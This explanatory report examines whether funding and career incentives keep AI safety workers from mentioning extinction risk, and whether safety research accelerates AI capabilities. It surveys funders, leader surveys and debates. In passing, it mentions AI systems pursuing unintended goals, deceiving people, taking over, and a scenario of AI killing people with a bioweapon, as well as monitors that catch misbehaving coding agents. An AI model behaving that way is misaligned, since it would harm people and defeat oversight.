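# Incentives against mentioning extinction risk in AI safety, and the charge that safety research speeds up AI capabilities

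## What are the two criticisms, and who makes up the field they are aimed at?

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from artificial intelligence. The field consists of the people who do this work and the foundations that fund them. These people work in AI companies, government institutes, universities, think tanks, campaign groups and small non-profits. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The field's central worry is that such a system might pursue goals nobody intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström judged that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for preventing this. He also distinguished AI safety from AI ethics, whose researchers deal mostly with harms from present-day systems,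 such as biased decisions, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, though the two overlap.

Two criticisms of the field recur, and many of the critics work in it themselves.

One criticism is that people get funding, jobs and a good reputation more easily if they do not mention human extinction in public, even when extinction is what worries them. Politicians and the public then hear about cyber-attacks or fraud from experts who mainly fear extinction.

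The other criticism is that research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable, more useful or quicker to arrive. If dangerous systems come sooner as a result, the research may do more harm than good.

The complaint about silence is that AI safety researchers act like a brake engineer who believes her company's new car could kill its driver, but talks to journalists only about worn tyres because colleagues who talk about deaths don't get promoted. The complaint about speed could apply to her even if she spoke frankly. If her brakes are excellent, drivers trust them and take bends faster, and the company fits a bigger engine. Either complaint can be true without the other, since one is about what she says and the other is about what her work does.

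People inside the field disagree on both points. *Big Picture AI Safety* is a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the field had made, some said it had supported the leading AI companies and so fed a race between them, which is close to the complaint that safety research speeds up capabilities. Some thought the field had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views, which is the opposite of the complaint that it avoids mentioning extinction risk. Nobody was available for interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential organisation that many of the respondents criticised.

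### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk includes extinction, but also outcomes in which people survive and lose their future for good, for example because AI systems hold all the power and never give it back. Most of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* understood existential risk as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, and some of them were thinking more of permanent damage to society than of a takeover by machines.

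The term "catastrophic risk" has no agreed threshold. People generally use it for the risk of very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, whether or not humanity recovers. Extinction would count as a catastrophe on any definition, but humanity would survive most catastrophes.

When a foundation has a programme on "catastrophic risks", an outsider cannot tell from the label whether it has extinction in mind. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than itself, but does not use the word "extinction". METR may be avoiding a frightening word, or it could equally be giving an exact description of a worry that is wider than extinction.

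### The statement of May 2023

The heads of the leading AI companies have themselves used the word "extinction". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did executives from Microsoft, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories that day.

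In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement brief to overcome this. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the internet forum post announcing it, they wrote that they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without being dismissed as extreme.

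The complaint about silence must therefore be about what people in the field say in their everyday work, when they write grant applications and job advertisements or talk to ministers and reporters.

### Capabilities and safety

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Safety researchers try to get the system to do what people want, find out beforehand whether it will, and limit the damage when it does not. For example, being able to write a working computer virus is a capability, and a model that has it is safe in that respect if it reliably refuses to write one for a criminal.

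In practice, researchers dispute where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, partly because one change can improve both a model's safety and its capabilities. A model that follows instructions more closely does less harm through misunderstanding and is also a better product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which output is better.

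Measuring AI capabilities raises a similar difficulty. METR has mostly studied what AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) can do, from small code edits to entire research projects. Governments can read its results as a warning, but developers can also use them as targets.

The field also includes tools that make AI safer to use, which may lead people to use more of it. Apollo Research (2026), another organisation that tests AI systems, is building software to monitor and control coding agents. A good monitor lets a firm catch an agent that misbehaves, but it also lets the firm give the agent work it would otherwise have kept for its staff.

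Whether these cases count as safety research depends on whether people define it by its purpose or its effect. People who go by purpose will count the monitor, while those who go by effect will want to know how many more agents firms run because of it.

A capability externality is an increase in AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. How much it matters depends on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a rival would have found the same technique a month later, the work brought it forward by a month. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities to narrow the gap between them. A project that adds a little to capabilities and a lot to safety could meet that standard, but a critic of the field may still object that nobody has measured either amount.

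### Who pays, and whom each part has to please

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research, and 500 work on policy, campaigning and similar work. Its author counted names on team pages and LinkedIn, looked at what each organisation had published, and then made what they called an intuitive guess. One reader inferred from the author's past revisions that the technical count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

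| Part of the field | Examples, with estimated staff in 2025 | Who pays | Whom it must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15), technical staff only | The company | Its managers, and behind them investors and customers |
| Outside evaluators | METR (31), Apollo Research (19) | Donors; sometimes investors and customers | Those who pay, and the companies that give access to models |
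| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute (75), European AI Office (50) | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials |
| Academics | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group (10) | Universities, foundations, governments, companies | Peer reviewers and grant committees |
| Think tanks | GovAI (40), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20) | Mostly foundations | Officials and company policy staff |
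| Campaign groups | PauseAI (20), ControlAI (10) | Donors | The public and lawmakers |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Wealthy individuals | Those individuals |

The incentives are clearest for company safety teams, because the firm that sells the model also pays the people who look for its faults. Funding and audiences are more mixed in the rest of the field.

METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones. But it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as one example.

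In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving the non-profit that hosted it to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a social purpose as well as to its shareholders. It has raised money from investors and plans to sell its monitoring tools while continuing to test leading developers' models. To protect its mission, it has reserved board seats for independent directors who are allowed to put that mission first.

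Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the largest government bodies of this kind. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, twice the technical figure in the 2025 estimate. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute's job is to inform ministers and allied governments. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has no regulatory power, so its early access to new models depends on good relations with the companies that build them. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. By the institute's own account, the project reached £27 million in February 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder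 Bulletin* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers.

Company money reaches universities too. A professor's salary may come from the university, but students and computing time depend on grants. Manifund lists a call for research on safety among multiple AI systems, worth up to $10 million, which Google DeepMind ran with the foundation Schmidt Sciences and others. American universities can also apply to a programme of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation, which offers awards of about $1.5 million for a year. Independent research groups draw on a similar mix of funding. FAR.AI, one of the larger groups, secured commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several foundations among its supporters, along with a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports.

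Think tanks need people in power to listen to them. Researchers at GovAI, for example, respond to requests for advice from AI companies on safety policies and from government bodies on public policy. Campaign groups depend much less on this access because they address the public and elected politicians directly. Campaigners, including some at ControlAI, are the strongest critics of silence about extinction risk.

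Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is by far the field's largest funder. Manifund, itself a small funder, estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, more than twice as much as all the other funders for which it has figures combined. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025, but Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

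### Three meanings of "incentive"

People who blame incentives for the field's silence about extinction risk can mean quite different things. A hypothetical example is a think tank preparing a briefing for a minister.

The most serious charge is deliberate concealment, in which the director means to leave a false impression. He thinks AI may kill everyone, decides the minister shouldn't know this, and presents the think tank's proposals as a way to deal with fraud.

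Self-censorship requires no plan and usually no instruction. An analyst might leave extinction risk out of her draft because she expects that mentioning it would make the minister stop reading or send the next grant elsewhere. She would still tell the minister what she thinks if he asked her directly.

A selection effect can change which risks a field talks about even when everyone speaks frankly. Suppose ten groups worried about extinction and ten worried about cyber-attacks apply to a foundation, and its staff find it easier to justify funding the cyber-attack groups to their board. After a few years, most of the groups that still exist talk about cyber-attacks, though none of the twenty has hidden its views or changed its mind.

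These mechanisms would leave different evidence. Concealment should show up in memos, or in private remarks that contradict public ones. Comparing what the same people say anonymously and under their own names could reveal self-censorship. Selection is harder to detect because the people who remain in the field never felt any pressure and will truthfully report none. The evidence for it is in records of who applied and who received funding.

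Selection can affect research as well as speech. A company with ten safety projects has a commercial reason to keep the ones that also improve its product, even if the researchers running them never consider this. The field's silence about extinction risk and its contribution to capabilities could then have a common cause, because funders would be shaping both what the field says and what it studies.

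## How would incentives keep people from mentioning extinction, and what else could explain the silence?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign of briefing lawmakers about superintelligence, believes the silence has a common cause, which he named "the Spectre" in February 2026. The name refers to a mixture of pressures that he thinks have discouraged worried people for ten years from telling the public and politicians that AI could kill everyone. He lists people's own unease, a community that rewards overly clever plans, enthusiasm for building the technology, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies.

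### Alfour's argument from a pattern

Alfour starts with the options open to someone worried about extinction. An investor can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join an AI company's safety team or, to avoid the conflict of interest, an outside evaluator or a government institute. A policy specialist can join one of the many think tanks that, according to Alfour, almost never mention extinction plainly to policymakers. A philanthropist can fund any of these. These are all respectable ways to act on the worry, and none requires telling voters or lawmakers about it.

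He then argues that so many convenient alternatives cannot be a coincidence, and that something must have selected for them. He offers his own fundraising as evidence, saying that potential donors repeatedly asked him why he did not do something less problematic. ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, before it found the money to concentrate on extinction. He says the people involved rarely notice that they are avoiding anything, because doing so feels like professionalism.

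The weak step in Alfour's argument is inferring the cause from the pattern. People can work on nearly any problem without warning the public about it. Someone worried about cancer can invest in a drug company, work in a laboratory or give money to a hospital, and nobody suspects her of hiding the fact that cancer kills. Alfour could answer that everybody knows about cancer, whereas most of the lawmakers his campaign meets have never heard that AI might cause extinction. That makes the silence more harmful, but it does not explain how it arose. His theory is also hard to refute. He grants that each alternative to warning the public is defensible on its own, so a good reason for choosing one cannot count against his theory.

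The donors' question is more direct evidence, but a donor who sincerely thought the other projects were better would have asked it too. Alfour also competes with those projects for money.

If he is right, the complaints about silence and speed are closely connected, because the pressures that keep people quiet also send them to work that helps AI developers. Money invested in Anthropic pays for more capable models, and developers can use much of what safety teams and evaluators produce. In a February 2026 survey, one leading figure in the field said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. Alfour's list cannot show how much such work helps the developers.

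The same ties have also helped people who want to speak out. Alfour most often shows lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement, which impresses them partly because the heads of the AI companies signed it. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has attacked effective altruism's entanglement with Anthropic. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available, and many people in AI safety came to the field through it. Bensinger still thinks the movement has on balance probably reduced existential risk from AI, though he is highly uncertain.

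### Soares on mistaking discomfort for evidence

Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) gives an explanation for the silence that doesn't involve donors or employers. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and when he wrote it he was about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares traces self-censorship to the speaker's own unease. For example, a policy adviser might fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, but talk to officials about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because that seems easier to accept. She would feel uncomfortable saying something so far from what people around her believe, and Soares suspects that she would mistake this discomfort for evidence that the officials would react badly. If she did bring up extinction, she would do it apologetically.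 The officials would notice that she seemed ashamed of the idea and treat it as shameful, and she would conclude that she had been right to avoid it.

In the discussion under the post, he said it is frank to tell someone "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", or to say that humanity should not be racing towards superintelligence. He even considers a developer frank if he says that all AI companies should ideally be shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. His examples of evasion sound more reasonable. They include saying that everybody can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, and asking people to pay attention to a very small chance of disaster because the consequences would be so large.

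These milder sentences are evasive only if the speaker believes something worse. A biologist whose main fear is an engineered pandemic could sincerely make the remark about bioweapons. So nobody can detect self-censorship from a transcript alone, and critics who count how often an organisation uses the word "extinction" are not measuring it.

Soares's main illustration is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. In this story, a group of advocates misjudged one listener. Soares could not name the official and chose the story to support his case, so it is weak evidence of how often advocates make this mistake.

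A commenter under Soares's post pointed out a case that fits neither fear of employers nor fear of officials. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon, yet its authors still use phrases such as "end up taking over" when they discuss it. They had already published the scenario under their own names, so softer wording would do little to protect them. Habit or tact seems a likelier reason.

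Soares also suspects that people get lost in arguments among themselves. When a politician asks how bad things look, they think about whether the risk is 25 per cent or above 90 per cent and answer hesitantly, forgetting that they are sure the situation is reckless. Another participant in the discussion doubted this and thought it mattered far more that many AI safety people work for AI companies. Encouragement might help people who misjudge how their audience would react, but it will do little for those who are right that their employer would not want them to mention extinction.

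### Do the silent people believe what the critics think they believe?

People might say little about extinction because they think it unlikely. The best evidence on this is a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published results for the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent, nine people said 70 per cent or more, and nobody said less than 5 per cent.

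Numbers that high make disbelief a poor explanation for silence among this group. But the survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and one respondent put extinction below 10 per cent while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that if AI systems took over, human extinction would follow in about a quarter of cases. A participant in the online discussion of the survey, who mostly agreed with him, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 9 per cent that AI takes over in that time and humanity then dies out. Someone with these beliefs who talks about "takeover" is naming an event she thinks is four times as likely as a takeover that leads to extinction, but she would still have good reason to tell a minister about a 9 per cent chance of extinction.

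Respondents also disagreed with the critics about which dangers need more work. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into the risk that a group of people uses AI to seize power. They leaned very slightly towards putting less into the risk of takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, mainly because of those who expect AI able to do most jobs to arrive after 2032. One respondent favoured work on human takeovers both because they are an important threat and because the threat may be "more legible to politicians and the public". The first reason is a sincere judgement about risk, and the second is the concern for palatability that Soares describes.

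The survey covered 59 leaders who chose to attend a meeting on existential risk, and they cannot represent the roughly 1,100 people who work in AI safety. Critics also complained that the organisers had invited people from a narrow group of like-minded organisations, and that widely read memos circulated before the meeting had stressed the danger of human takeovers. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about these questions beforehand and had probably answered before reading the memos.

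Opinion is more mixed among AI experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes selected written answers from a survey of them. One respondent thought that corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing risk than an AI destroying humanity. Another objected to the assumption that catastrophe would come from a rogue AI, since it could come from harm to society that builds up slowly. Because these answers are a selection, they don't show how common such views are.

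### Could they simply think other work more useful?

A person can believe that extinction is likely and still think that talking about it is a poor use of her time. One of Alfour's readers argued that a good physicist should probably study how AI models work inside, and leave politicians to people who are good at talking to them. Campaigners also need the results of technical work, and they would have fewer to cite if the researchers who test AI models all became campaigners. Another reader found that when Ben Lake, a British member of parliament who supports ControlAI's campaign, gave a speech on superintelligence, he talked at length about Apollo Research's experiments on worrying behaviour in AI models.

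The leaders' survey is some evidence against this defence. Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices, while only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Respondents may think technical research is valuable but already well funded, but they seem unlikely to consider public advocacy a waste of effort.

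However, advocacy need not mention extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs or mental health. A campaigner who accepts this would leave extinction out because of evidence about audiences, even if that evidence is weak.

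Researchers' tastes may also explain some of the silence. One reader of Alfour's essay suggested that some researchers study the insides of AI models because they enjoy it, and tell themselves that they do it to prevent extinction. A field that recruits many people who like technical puzzles will produce a lot of technical research and little public discussion of extinction, even if nobody pressures them to stay quiet.

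Incentives and self-censorship both play a part in one common line of reasoning. Some people would like AI development to stop but think that's impossible, so they support smaller measures and keep quiet about their larger wish so that officials will take them seriously. They don't lie outright, but Alfour still thinks this is dishonest, because he believes anyone who works on AI policy and believes in extinction risk should make that belief very clear. Whether Alfour is right depends on whether advisers owe ministers their full view or only true answers to the questions they are asked. Either way, a minister who hears only about reporting requirements will probably underestimate how worried the adviser is.

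### Could they think "stop" is the wrong demand?

Many campaigners who mention extinction also demand that companies stop building superintelligence. One commenter under Soares's post could not honestly join them. The commenter puts the risk at around 25 per cent and thinks that, at that level, a movement to stop AI makes things much worse in many possible futures. The commenter compared the campaigners to Iranian leftists who confidently declared that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. In the commenter's view, the leftists were right in a sense, but theirs was a poor message to broadcast because so much depended on how the regime ended. The 1979 revolution brought clerical rule, and the new government crushed the left.

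The analogy is a good reason to specify what kind of stop one wants, who would enforce it and for how long. It is a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the danger, because anyone can tell a lawmaker that the risk is 25 per cent while admitting they don't yet know what the lawmaker should do. Someone replied in the same discussion that many people in the field privately think the situation is unacceptable and would stop it if they could do so safely, but outsiders hear them say only that stopping is naive. One participant admitted to sometimes making this mistake.

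Another reader of Alfour's essay held back because he distrusted governments. He found the arguments for extinction risk fairly convincing, but expected that any thorough ban would require controls on hardware, software and perhaps private life that he would hate to live under. Someone with these views may stay silent even if they have no job or grant to protect.

### The opposite charge, that incentives reward talk of extinction

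Critics outside the AI safety field often complain that it talks about extinction too much. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that takes existential risk seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought the claims were closer to religion than research.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain how money and commercial interest could encourage talk of extinction. They work at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against harms from automated systems. They point out that Coefficient Giving directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that one of its fellowships placed a policy specialist with a senator who later helped lead the United States Senate's work on AI. They add that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because profits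 continue if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Rules against manipulating users, by contrast, would cost companies money now.

The grants show that funders pay for research on the problem, but not that recipients benefit from mentioning extinction in public. Both sets of critics could be right about money if worrying about extinction helps a person get into the field, but telling a minister about that worry harms her prospects later. Incentives could also work in both directions if, as the pseudonymous outsider funnyfranco (2025) claims in *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, the field rewards people for describing a danger that research might still solve and shuns those who call extinction inevitable. The essay offers no hiring or grant records to support this claim, so it is only a hypothesis.

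Defenders of the field reply that companies have little commercial reason to hype extinction risk. If lawmakers believed that AI was likely to kill everyone, they would have reason to shut the industry down, which would cost companies far more than rules against biased image generators. This argument is convincing only if lawmakers take the warning literally. Many people find extinction so outlandish that they hear the warning as a boast about how powerful the product is, which gives the company publicity without leading to regulation.

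The companies have not all taken the same position, either. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues argued against making extinction a global priority. They accept that most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere. But they argue that talk of extinction could crowd out work on surveillance, biased decisions and job losses without anyone intending it, because governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention.

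Richards and colleagues also claim that this crowding out happens in only one direction, so that work on present harms does not get in the way of work on extinction. Limited attention alone would not make it one-way. If a parliament has time for only one AI law this year, a law on deepfakes displaces a law on superintelligence, which is very close to Alfour's complaint. So they also have to assume that work on present dangers lowers the risk of extinction. They argue that it does because an AI would depend on humans until they had automated mining, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each stage. This will not reassure someone who expects superintelligence to arrive quickly or to persuade people to help it.

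### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent.

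Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance after correcting for the number of tests. Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

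One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

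The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, whereas Richards and his co-authors were worried mostly about parliaments, funders and research agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the findings are evidence against individuals being distracted, but don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

The distraction theory gets limited support from what institutions did after the extinction statement of May 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. But three of the four discussions about risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November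 covered subjects related to existential risk. The British government said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms. Nobody knows how much attention those harms would have received without the statement.

All of this tests whether talk of extinction does damage. It doesn't show whether people exaggerate the risk because they benefit from doing so. Showing that would require evidence that they claim a higher risk than they believe.

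### Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

Each explanation predicts something that a researcher could look for.

| Explanation for what people say about extinction | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Employers or funders put pressure on them | They speak more plainly after leaving the job or securing independent money |
| Funders select quieter groups | Among otherwise similar applicants, those who mention extinction receive fewer grants |
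| They misjudge their audience | They speak more plainly after seeing officials react well, with the same job and the same funder |
| They think extinction unlikely | Their anonymous estimates are low and match what they say in public |
| They think other work more useful | They state the risk readily when asked, and change their work if they learn that it helps less |
| They reject the demand to stop | They describe the risk in public but do not call for a halt |
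| They exaggerate for money or attention | Their public estimates are higher than their anonymous ones |

Soares reports one small observation that fits the explanation that people misjudge their audience. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, had thought even its mild wording was slightly too controversial. When national security professionals and other prominent people praised Soares's book, the friend admitted that this was "slightly breaking" their picture of what people could say in politics. But the friend was still not sure that the bill should have been bolder, since a warm reception in 2025 does not prove that there would have been one in 2023.

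A larger test could use confidential estimates from the leaders' survey if the survey's organisers asked about extinction separately from disempowerment. An independent researcher would then have to compare each person's answer with their speeches, briefings and grant applications.

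## Do funders favour organisations that avoid the subject?

One married couple gives more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Their preferences could shape what the field says in public, even if they never asked anyone to keep quiet about extinction. Critics have reasonable evidence that the couple's reluctance to defend awkward grants affects who gets money, but there is much weaker evidence that funders penalise talk of extinction in particular.

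### Where the money comes from

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The staff of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) look for projects and recommend grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them. In a 2026 recruitment notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI projects that year. Manifund has made rough estimates for the main funders:

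| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Tuna and Moskovitz's money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises several large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
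| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |

If these estimates are right, Coefficient's share of the money Manifund counted will fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026.

Coefficient admits that its dominance is a problem. In October 2025 it published an appeal to other donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the funding, and asked new donors to correct the two organisations' blind spots. It estimated that it could usually offer a new donor projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make, partly because Good Ventures had passed over some excellent projects and partly because policy groups have more influence when their money comes from several funders.

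In the same appeal, Coefficient warned donors about engineered viruses, deceptive AI systems and loss of control, but did not mention extinction. Applicants who read it could reasonably conclude that they should use the same terms. This would put mild pressure on them at most, and Coefficient may simply have chosen the dangers it had the best experimental evidence for.

Groups that want to restrict AI can also apply to Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. But the fund expects to give only about 3 per cent as much as Coefficient Giving in 2026.

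A rejection from Coefficient is weak evidence of bias, because Coefficient has many ordinary reasons to say no. Under the recruitment notice, a commenter who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why Coefficient needed more staff to spend its money when he could immediately name five organisations that could use another $10 million. A Coefficient manager replied that a good group might be waiting in a queue, might have received a large grant recently, or might want other donors so that it didn't depend on Coefficient. A late-2024 guide for donors, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, gives further reasons, including that many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence and that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns.

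Coefficient's shortage of staff may still increase its influence over what people in the field say. It has closed one open call for proposals so that its staff can spend more time designing projects and recruiting people to found them. These founders have little need to censor themselves, because Coefficient chose their groups' purpose before recruiting them. One project on its list is a credible scorecard of AI companies, which suggests that Coefficient isn't trying to please those companies.

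### The argument over reputation

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas of work, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It explained that it had spread its leaders' time too thinly, and stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It did not publish a list of the areas, but Open Philanthropy's announcement, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), gave one example. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, might deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

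Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. In the comments on the announcement, he guessed that Good Ventures was largely trying to protect its owners' reputation and avoid "weird" subjects. He described the new policy as "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". He argued that AI risk is too complicated for researchers to understand if a funder decides in advance which conclusions they may reach. Habryka had a stake in the argument, since Lightcone could apparently no longer receive Good Ventures money.

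Moskovitz first called Habryka's guess "basically right", and added that the harm fell on the whole movement as well as on him and his wife. He said research on digital minds, for example, encouraged people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines like the Terminator, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later withdrew his agreement because he felt readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. Reputation was only one of his concerns, he wrote, since every grant also uses up energy, attention and political influence, and he has less of these than he has money. He also felt personally responsible for what his grants made possible, and was tired of finding out that he had paid for someone he loathed to have a platform.

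A group that is hard to defend in public will find it harder to get money from Moskovitz, whether he is protecting his reputation or his time.

It is less clear that talking about extinction makes a group hard to defend. Moskovitz did not want AI risk to sound like science fiction, and a blunt warning that AI will kill everyone might well sound that way to him. But he also wrote that AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' resources. Another participant pointed out that most of the previous year's hostile press coverage of effective altruism was about areas that Good Ventures was keeping, including existential risk from AI. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment about extinction would probably have cut those areas first.

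Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he said he had not intended one and would try to reduce it. He was talking about Open Philanthropy's staff, and he was taking Habryka's word for how they felt, since he did not work in their office. Neither man mentioned extinction in this exchange. A chilling effect on staff could still affect applicants. If a grantmaker stops recommending projects that she expects the donor to dislike, the applicants will be turned down without learning why.

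Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, gave a different picture later in 2024. He wrote that several of the groups it funded regularly criticised leading AI companies in their official statements, though "too infrequently". He also thought that most outsiders' guesses about why Open Philanthropy had refused a grant were wrong. One of his colleagues later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. The examples show that a group could criticise the companies and keep its funding, but not how many groups held back. They also provide little evidence about extinction risk, since a group can criticise a company's security without mentioning extinction.

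Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did seem happy to work with its own critics. He suspected that Good Ventures was less tolerant, and that a group could lose its grant for criticising Moskovitz in public. Later events are some evidence against that suspicion. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka told Moskovitz that Moskovitz's giving was, overall, "quite bad for the world". In 2026 Habryka announced a fund, Lightcone Commons, which expects to give away about $20 million this year, and according to Manifund, Moskovitz is among its first donors.

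The best-documented case of selection by Good Ventures concerns party politics. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but that good projects were scarce. Habryka thought people were less likely to start such projects if they knew the largest donor was reluctant to fund them. Both could be right, because records of rejected applicants don't include groups that were never founded. Those records would also miss any groups that were never founded because people expected donors to dislike talk of extinction.

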